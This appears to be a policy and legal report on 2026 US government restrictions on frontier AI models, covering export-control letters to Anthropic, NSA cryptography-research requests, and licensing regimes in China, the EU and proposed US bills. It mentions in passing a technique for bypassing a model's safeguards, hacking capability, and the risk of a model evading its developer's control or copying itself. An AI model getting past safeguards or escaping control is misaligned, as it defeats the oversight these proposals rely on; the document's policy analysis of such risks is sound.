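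Anthropic's staff met officials virtually, and its technical experts went to the Commerce Department on 15 June, News Times reported. On 26 June, Lutnick sent another letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but left the controls on Fable in place. The department had looked at "diversion risks", the danger that a product ends up with someone who should not have it, and Lutnick had decided that the safeguards were adequate. He wrote that the talks had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's return and fallout*.

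Legally, the annex was a list of exemptions. Anthropic would not have needed a licence to serve a US organisation whose staff were all American. But the company could not sort its users by nationality, so in practice the annex determined who could use Mythos.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that, by the company's own measurements, blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The figure doesn't show how well Fable would resist other techniques. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The new filter flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If weaker models could already do what it now blocks, it gave customers more false alarms and added very little security.

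The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and some of its computing power for joint research. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

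After the controls ended, no export rule specific to these models stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos 5 to its foreign Glasswing partners. Anthropic still limited the model to US organisations that the government had approved, so the government continued to influence access even without the order.

### From the statute to the letter

The Commerce Department's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Most American products can go to most countries without a licence, so BIS had to find a rule that allowed it to require one for these two models. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the letter to Anthropic cited two:

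1. Section 4817(b)(1) of the act lets the department put interim controls on "emerging" or "foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. The section specifically mentions telling a person that they need a licence.
2. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. BIS can do so when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

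Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is informed" letter. It binds only the company that receives it, and BIS does not have to publish it, whereas an ordinary regulation applies to everyone and appears in the Federal Register. BIS used such letters in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced AI chips to China before it issued a general rule. Greenberg Traurig describes the June order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

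Until BIS grants a licence, the company may not export the product.

The order applied to people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The rule normally exempts permanent residents and some refugees. It long predates AI and lets the government control knowledge that someone could take home. For example, a chip company may need a licence before a foreign engineer can work on certain designs.

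Both legal grounds have weaknesses. Section 4817 applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the Anthropic controls had gone through no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He may have meant that the department can issue an interim letter first and consult later. This is hard to reconcile with the section's wording, which limits interim controls to technologies already identified, although it would make sense in an emergency. The second ground concerns military intelligence services in a short list of countries, yet the letter covered customers in every country. The government's best answer is that a narrower order would not have worked because Anthropic could not tell a Chinese intelligence officer from a Canadian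 student.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Even a valid letter can only control exports. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog identifies the unsettled question behind the June order, which is whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt to its model and gets a reply. The answer depends on what crosses the border:

| What happens | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
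| The developer copies the model's weights to a server abroad | Yes |
| A foreign engineer in California reads the model's controlled source code | Yes, a deemed export |
| A customer abroad sends a prompt to a US server and gets an answer | Disputed |
| The answer contains controlled information, such as a weapon design | Probably, but only of that information |

Hosted use is arguably not an export, because the customer receives only text, not the model. In a series of advisory opinions beginning in 2009, BIS told cloud companies that renting out computing power, or letting customers use software that stays on the provider's machines, was generally not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if existing law clearly covered remote access.

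The opposing argument rests on what customers can do with the text a model produces. If a model writes a working attack for someone in another country, its developer has sent software across the border. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* observes that with a hosted model "the technology remains centralized while the capability becomes globally available". If the law covers only the weights, a foreign intelligence service could get most of the benefit of a model without anyone exporting it.

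Under the existing rules, the companies have the stronger argument about ordinary use. The government's reasoning applies much better to particular dangerous answers than to every prompt from a foreigner, and most of what people ask Fable has nothing to do with hacking. However, the uncertainty favours the government, because a company that ignores a letter and later loses in court could face penalties for a very large number of unlicensed exports.

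### Why requests are hard to refuse

On a Friday afternoon in June, the government took only a few hours to shut down a commercial product, without holding a hearing or publishing an explanation. Axios called the result an "ad hoc regulatory regime". Less than two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit its preview of GPT-5.6.

A company that receives a request has to weigh what it would lose by agreeing against the risk of an order. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in preview, and the controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. If only lost days mattered, refusing would have been better unless the chance of an order was above about 72%. But when OpenAI agreed to the preview, nobody knew how long Anthropic's models would stay offline. An order issued after launch also breaks products that customers have already built on the model, so even a fairly small risk of one could have persuaded OpenAI to agree.

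The pressure may extend beyond the known cases. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that NSA reviews resembled a secret regulatory regime. VandeHei did not name the models or explain what happened when the government rejected one, so this is weaker evidence than the Commerce Department's letters.

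Companies also have reasons to cooperate. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without a government order, and OpenAI briefed officials on GPT-5.6 early and had its own reasons to stage the release. A developer whose model helped cause a serious attack would face lawsuits, lost customers and probably stricter laws. Anthropic even supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided Congress sets up a transparent and fair process.

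These explanations are compatible. Self-interest explains the early briefings and the decision to stage a release well, but it explains less well why OpenAI let officials clear individual customers, which it openly disliked. OpenAI's belief that cooperating was the fastest way to a wider release could reflect fear of an order, or just a wish to stay on good terms with a government that also buys its products.

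### The NSA and codebreaking research

The New York Times reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused research into cryptography at the NSA's request. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. The reported request went further than limiting access to a finished product.

A Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) gave more detail. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google had also stopped, in November, and one of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The NSA was considering three further measures:

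- Researchers in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption.
- The NSA would get the first look at any important codebreaking result.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them.

The accounts conflict on what the NSA asked for and who agreed. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) describes a directive that would also stop academics from using AI for encryption research, and says the NSA's legal authority is unclear. VandeHei reports a request and says it is uncertain whether every company complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) says the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December.

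In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the government. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new federal standards for encryption that can resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings, were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks, and had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They announced no pause and did not mention a request for one.

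In the statement, the companies also defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read this as pushback against restrictions on American companies. Altman was more accommodating in a podcast broadcast the next day, saying the government had "correctly" decided that it should determine who sees what in such research. He may simply agree with the NSA on this subject, which would be evidence against coercion in OpenAI's case.

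The case for a pause is that widely used encryption takes years to replace, and a thief or spy who obtained findings about a mathematical weakness in it could use them in the meantime. Even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to finish moving their own systems to new encryption. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' work.

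The argument against the pause is that it stops only those who obey it. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One source pointed out that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, adds a reason to doubt that the NSA would be a good gatekeeper. The agency breaks codes as well as protecting them, and it secretly influenced a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys, which the government later withdrew.

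The NSA has no general power to license private research. The executive order on classified information covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it, so officials can't classify a company's own mathematics. The agency faced the same problem around 1980, when academics started publishing work on cryptography. It settled for a voluntary system in which researchers could send it papers for comment before publication.

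Export law is a possible legal basis for such requests, but it exempts basic research of the kind scientists ordinarily publish. The exemption does not apply if the researchers have accepted national security restrictions on sharing their work. A company that agrees to a voluntary pause and keeps its findings confidential may therefore make it easier for the government to control those findings later.

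### Authority from Congress

Officials can ask a company for something without any special legal power, but they need authority from Congress or the Constitution to force it to comply. The classic case is *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Executive Order 14409's clause against licensing does not settle whether the June letter was lawful, because the letter was based on a different law.

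The best argument against the department's letter is that Congress wrote the export act to control goods and technology leaving the country, and the department used it to recall a service from domestic customers. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter sent to Lutnick six days later, describes the order as one that "appears to represent a significant new application" of export powers. Courts are often suspicious when an agency finds a large new power in an existing law. The Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* in February 2026 that a law allowing the president to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not allow tariffs. A judge could similarly rule that the export act does not cover hosted AI models until Congress mentions them.

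The government would reply that the export act, unlike the law in the tariff case, explicitly provides for the tool the government used. Congress authorised licences, interim controls and notices to individual companies, and it left the list of technologies open because it could not predict them. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on threats from abroad. This argument would be quite strong for a letter that kept model weights away from foreign military intelligence, but considerably weaker for one that required a licence for routine use abroad, such as a French accountant asking Fable about a spreadsheet.

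### Administrative procedure

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires federal agencies to give notice of a new rule, take public comments and explain their decision, and it lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. The export act exempts the department's export control work from most of these provisions, including the usual right to challenge a decision in court.

A company can still argue that officials broke the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers under the act, but such cases are hard to win. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made the second argument after the department put it on an export blacklist. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled that Esquel was unlikely to succeed because it had not shown an obvious violation of the act. Anthropic would have had a better case than Esquel if a court agreed that a prompt is not an export, because the department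 would then have been regulating something the act does not cover.

Supporters of the exemption argue that public notice would defeat the purpose of an urgent control. If the department had announced in May that it might restrict Fable in July, foreign intelligence services could have used it heavily until then. Critics can answer that urgency justifies acting without notice, but not withholding the reasons afterwards. Even a short written explanation would have let Anthropic address the problem sooner and other developers learn from it.

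A voluntary request is also hard to challenge, because courts generally review only final decisions with legal consequences, and a request has none on paper. Courts make an exception for guidance that an agency treats as binding in practice, and a federal appeals court applied it to an environmental agency's guidance in 2000. The August framework could fall under the same exception if there were proof that the government punished developers who declined a review, or blocked their launches. Protect Democracy's lawsuit seeks some of the relevant records, but it concerns access to documents and will not decide whether the framework is lawful.

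### Prior restraint and code as speech

A prior restraint is an order that blocks speech in advance, and American courts treat it as the most serious kind of censorship. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Where the law allows officials to review speech in advance, as with film censorship boards in the 1960s, the Court has required quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. The June letter did not offer Anthropic either of these protections.

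These protections apply only if releasing a model counts as speech. The most useful precedents are challenges to the export licences that the government required for encryption software in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999, a panel of federal appeals judges held that source code was expression and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. Another appeals court ruled in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects code, but left open how much regulation the amendment allows.

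The government's best argument is that code does things as well as expressing ideas. In 2001, another appeals court upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. The same reasoning could support limits on a model that breaks into computers. Model weights are also harder to defend as expression than Bernstein's program, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn from them the way another programmer could from his code.

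The argument that code is speech is weakest for hosted models, because their users never see the code. Anthropic would have to argue instead that Fable's answers are speech, or that Americans have a right to receive them. Courts have barely begun to consider these arguments. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that a chatbot's output was speech. If the answers are speech, it would be hard for the government to justify an order blocking all of them because a few are dangerous.

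Cryptography research has much stronger protection, because a mathematical paper is plainly speech. The government has occasionally won a temporary ban on publishing technical information. In 1979, a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. A working method for breaking bank encryption might justify a narrow, temporary ban. Requiring clearance for all cryptography research would be much harder to defend, because it would restrict harmless work along with dangerous work before anyone knew the results.

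### Informal coercion after *NRA v. Vullo*

The government can't avoid the First Amendment by getting a private company to censor for it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers to stop doing business with the group because it supported gun rights. According to the NRA, Vullo told one insurer that she would go easier on unrelated violations if it helped. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if the allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise and persuade, but they may not threaten a private party to punish or suppress views they dislike.

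Judges decide whether a message was a threat by looking at its wording, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient saw it as a threat, and whether it mentioned bad consequences. Some of these factors suggest the request to OpenAI was a threat. It came while Anthropic's models were offline, and Lutnick, who had ordered the export controls, personally warned OpenAI not to start its preview too early. But no published message threatened OpenAI with export controls, and the company also expected to benefit from agreeing.

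*Vullo* also protects only speech, so a company would first have to show that releasing a model is speech. Even then, the government would probably reply that it wanted to prevent hacking and did not care what opinions GPT-5.6 expressed. The December request fits the precedent better because it concerns research. A scientist whose employer stopped a project under a real threat from the NSA could argue that the agency had suppressed a paper it had no power to ban.

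A second ruling from 2024 makes such cases difficult for anyone except the company. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, social media users accused federal officials of pressuring platforms to remove their posts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the users could not show that the officials had caused the removals or would cause more, since the platforms had their own reasons for moderating content. A security firm left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would have the same problem, because OpenAI might have left it out anyway. The company has the best evidence of a threat, but it also risks the most by suing, because the same officials will review its next model.

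Anthropic has taken that risk. In March 2026, after a dispute over military uses of its models, it sued over the War Department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the label, finding that it was probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. The next month, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related label. When the export order came in June, Anthropic disagreed publicly but complied and negotiated, and it had both models back in less than three weeks. A lawsuit might have taken longer, and losing it would have given the Commerce Department a precedent to use against other developers.

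## Licensing systems in force and proposed

No US law requires a developer to get permission before it releases an AI model. China comes close to requiring permission for public chatbots. The European Union (EU) puts duties on the developers of powerful models but lets them launch without approval. In 2026, members of Congress, researchers and Anthropic proposed new rules for the United States, some much closer to a licence than others.

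### The parts of a licence

Whoever designs a licensing system has to settle seven points. For new medicines in the United States, which need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the answers are roughly these:

1. Trigger: a company needs approval for any new drug it wants to sell across state lines.
2. Proof: it must test the drug, normally in several rounds of trials on people, and hand over the results.
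3. Decision-maker: the FDA decides, sometimes after asking outside experts.
4. Deadline: the agency aims to decide within ten months of accepting a standard application, or six months for a priority one.
5. Standard: the company must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works, and the FDA weighs its benefits against its risks.
6. Appeal: after a refusal, the company can ask for a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court.
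7. After approval: the company must report side effects, and the FDA can withdraw the approval.

The effect of a missed deadline also matters. A drug stays off the market if the authority's decision is late, but where a government can only object, the product can go on sale before officials decide. The voluntary US framework for frontier models publicly settles few of these points.

### China's filing system

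China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials read this condition broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. The measures exempt companies that develop a model or use it internally without offering it to the public.

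Filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is formally a registration rather than a permit, but providers wait for the CAC to accept the filing before they open a chatbot to the public. A provincial office checks the documents and tests the service, and then the CAC reviews it in Beijing. The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. An app built on a model that has already completed this process needs only a simpler local registration.

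The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since November 2025. It sets these minimum test sizes and pass marks:

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions, from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
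| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions, from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

The provider can run these tests itself or hire a laboratory. The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, sorted into groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights.

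These tests would do little to control cyber capability, because they measure the content of a model's answers rather than its hacking ability. A model as strong as Sol could pass, and a weak one could fail for producing political content. The 90% pass mark also allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable for rude remarks but would be far too loose for working attacks on a power grid.

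The Chinese system has two features that the US arrangement lacks. Applicants know the pass marks in advance, and they must show that the model refuses no more than 5% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects such as Chinese history. OpenAI published no such refusal limit for the GPT-5.6 preview. A regulator could set a similar limit for harmless security work.

The measures set no time limit for the whole review, which often takes months, and they create no special appeal process for a provider whose filing the CAC does not accept.

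### The EU's duties without prior approval

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will, but does not need the Commission's permission to launch the model. It must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

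*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU threshold is lower than those in US bills and that the EU can also designate smaller models directly. The US bills cover only disasters, typically those causing more than 50 or 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the EU also covers harms to society such as large-scale manipulation.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a developer to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not these powers.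 Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025.

OpenAI therefore had to follow the EU rules when it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, but the Commission could not have fined it for another 24 days. Even now, a dangerous model could reach European customers before officials acted, because the Commission would have to find the problem and then order a change. Under a licensing system, the developer would have to wait for approval before releasing the model.

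### The case for approval regulation

Researchers argued for stricter rules well before Mythos Preview. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and co-authors, described three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once people have access to a model, and the abilities soon spread to other models. Punishing a developer after a disaster may therefore come too late. The paper proposed safety standards, registration of developers and ways to enforce compliance, with licensing as one of the stronger options. Mythos Preview was a good example of the first problem, since Anthropic had not trained it for hacking.

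Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) turned the idea into a design for approval regulation, in which a company may not market a product until a regulator has approved it on the basis of experiments. The largest AI projects would need approval before training and again before deployment, and monitoring would continue afterwards. Salvador also noted that developers might deploy without permission, that nobody has settled what makes a model ready, and that tests can be unreliable. A regulator would also need to approve safe models quickly and limit paperwork.

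Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested introducing a similar system in steps. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval in advance, as some dangerous biology experiments and rocket launches do. Before deployment, a regulator could demand more tests, better safeguards or further training. Governments could enforce this by denying advanced chips to companies that did not comply. Belfield would use computing power as the trigger because developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it.

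Belfield expected the burden to be small, because few companies could afford frontier training runs and each would do only one or two a year. Releases now come faster than that suggests. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a three-month review of the first would still have been under way when the second was ready.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, concluded that approval regulation would probably survive a constitutional challenge if Congress passed a law authorizing it. They thought a greater obstacle was that agency procedure is slow compared with AI progress. They would let a regulator control training, the publication of weights and API access separately. That division makes sense because only the publication of weights is irreversible.

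Toh and Jain would regulate users as well as models. An independent body would rate each model on its capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record, then place it in one of three tiers according to the strictest rating. Only vetted organisations could use models in the top tier. Under a strict reading, this rule would have kept Sol out of ChatGPT permanently, a much harsher restriction than a 13-day preview.

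### Medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants

Supporters of approval regulation usually cite industries that already have it. Mark and Scher favor the FDA's process because a company deals with the regulator at every stage, which makes surprises after approval less likely. A staged release also slightly resembles a clinical trial, since a small group tries the product first. But a drug trial measures harm to the people who take the drug, while the main danger from Sol was that someone might use it to attack the computers of people outside the preview.

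The FDA's review process would be too slow for AI. A ten-month review beginning at the start of the GPT-5.6 preview would have ended in late April 2027, long after OpenAI released a stronger model. Developers can also change a hosted model's filters at any time, whereas a drug's formula stays the same after approval. Such changes make an old approval less reliable, but they also let the developer fix a problem without a recall.

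The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design first and the factory that builds it separately. AI would not need the second step, because copies of a model are identical. Aviation also has an agreed measure of safety, which AI testing lacks. Engineers must show that a failure that would destroy an airliner is extremely unlikely, at roughly one per billion flight hours. The FAA lets manufacturers' own staff do much of the certification work, which investigators criticised after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own tests would have the same weakness.

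Nuclear licensing is the closest match to Salvador's two approvals, because a plant has traditionally needed one permit for construction and another for operation. Belfield points out that operators must also write a "safety case", a structured argument that the plant is acceptably safe. Belfield also notes that frontier AI depends on a few large, expensive and visible sites. Mark and Scher would apply the nuclear requirement for built-in accident prevention to AI, for example by keeping a model off outside networks and stopping it from copying itself elsewhere. However, US regulators took nearly four years, from 2008 to 2012, to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and a frontier model would be obsolete after a wait that long.

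Experience in these industries supports monitoring after approval and involving the regulator early. It is much less helpful for the test itself, because their regulators rely on standards built up over decades of accidents and trials. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell point out that it is hard to say where one AI product ends and another begins, that the possible harms are deeply uncertain, and that many companies may contribute to a single system. An AI regulator would therefore make many mistakes at first. The case for requiring a licence while the tests are poor depends on whether mistakenly approving a dangerous model would be so much worse than delaying a safe one that the delay is justified.

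### The FRONTIER Act

The main frontier AI bill in the US Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would not require developers to wait for government approval. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The House sent it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and gives bigger developers more duties. The strictest rules apply to companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them. As training methods improve, developers will be able to build dangerous models with less computing power, and the bill would not cover some of those models.

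A developer would have to publish a report on a new model, including its assessment of catastrophic risk, by the time it deploys the model. If it released the model under confidentiality rules for security reasons, it could send the report to the Commerce Department and publish it later. That exception would suit a small preview. The developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for violating these requirements.

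The bill would require each of the largest developers to hire a verification organisation that is licensed by the Commerce Department and independent of the AI industry. The organisation would assess the company's safety rules and practices at least every six months, but it would not approve each model. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary.

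The secretary could then suspend or restrict a model in two stages:

- A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. If it asked for a hearing within ten days, the department would have to hold one and decide within 30 days of the request, with the burden of justifying the order.
- A final order would need written reasons and could last 90 days, renewable on new findings. The developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington.

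The bar for an order is lower than the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" suggests. The bill defines that phrase as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A risk could therefore be "present" today even if the disaster were years away.

The bill would have changed the June dispute between the Commerce Department and Anthropic. If the department had issued a provisional order on 12 June instead of using export controls, and Anthropic had asked for a hearing that day, the department would have had until 12 July to decide and, if it upheld the order, until 19 July to issue a final one. The export controls ended on 30 June, so the bill's process could have kept the models offline longer. During that time, Anthropic could have gone to court only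 with a constitutional claim, but it would have received reasons for the order and a list of conditions for ending it.

The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over a restriction imposed any other way. Officials could try to avoid this limit by citing a different reason, such as the danger of a foreign intelligence service using the model, which is close to one of the legal grounds in the June letter.

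In exchange, states could not impose their own catastrophic-risk rules on developers' transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets.

Two other Senate proposals go further than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. A 2025 bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before they reach the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This is the closest of these bills to a licence, although models would not necessarily have to pass the tests. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care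 on AI companies.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 10 June, Anthropic asked Congress to make independent safety tests mandatory, two days before the government shut down the company's models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also said that governments should have legal authority to block dangerous deployments. The proposal covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Quartz (2026).

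In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices. The bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A judge in Washington, D.C., would decide whether to block a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

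The Commerce Department would therefore have to persuade a court before it could block a model. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would not defer to the department or to the outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

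The evaluators are another weak point. They would register with the department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. But they would certify their own competence, and the department could not set standards for them. Developers would choose their evaluators and could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. According to Hashim, the draft is stronger than the FRONTIER Act in a few areas, including company security and the risks of AI that automates AI research.

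*Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) said the criticism had put Anthropic "on the defensive". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had promised to rewrite part of the draft. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the role of the courts. He argued that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that the government could never use it. He compared the process to court orders against urgent workplace and chemical dangers.

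Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that ordinary workplace accidents are a poor comparison because some AI disasters could be permanent, and that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue later. Mowshowitz accepted that officials might abuse this power, but noted that the Fable order showed they already had it in practice, with no formal procedure for using it.

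Mowshowitz's argument is stronger in a true emergency, since an attacker could do a lot of damage while lawyers prepared a case. But the June order is a good argument for bringing in a judge soon afterwards. Anthropic's tests suggested that weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable, and a court could have asked the government to explain why the order was still worthwhile. The FRONTIER Act allows fast action, but a hearing before a judge within a week or two would protect developers better than its 45-day provisional orders.

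Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from an unpredictable government. If so, it leaves a large gap, because Cimino said the proposal would not replace export controls, and the Commerce Department could presumably send Anthropic another letter like the one in June. The FRONTIER Act would give the company more protection against such a letter.

### Changes that keep the system voluntary

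In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes keeping Executive Order 14409 but changing two parts of it. The group objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. Under its proposal, research centres that work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the models, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does.

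Published criteria would clearly help companies that want early access. The new assessors would be less independent than they seem. Although they don't rely on AI developers for money, they depend on the Defense Department, whose own staff want to use the models. They could also lengthen a review that is supposed to take no more than 30 days.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September focuses on companies' internal controls. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start before they have common standards to apply. The accord does not require a company to pass an audit before releasing a model.

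### The systems compared

| System | Trigger | Proof | Who decides | Deadline | Standard | Appeal | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing | Public service that could influence opinion | Tests of data, answers and refusals | The CAC | None for the whole review | Published pass marks | No special appeal | Officials can order changes |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Developer's own tests and safeguards | Commission, usually after release | Two weeks to notify | Developer has assessed and reduced systemic risks | EU courts | Incident reports, possible recall and fines |
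| Approval regulation (*Certified Safe*) | Largest AI projects | Experiments showing safety | A regulator | For Congress to set | Not yet settled | For Congress to set | Continued monitoring |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ operations | Risk report; outside assessment of the largest developers | Commerce secretary, in emergencies | 45 days for a provisional order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing, then court | Assessments at least every six months |
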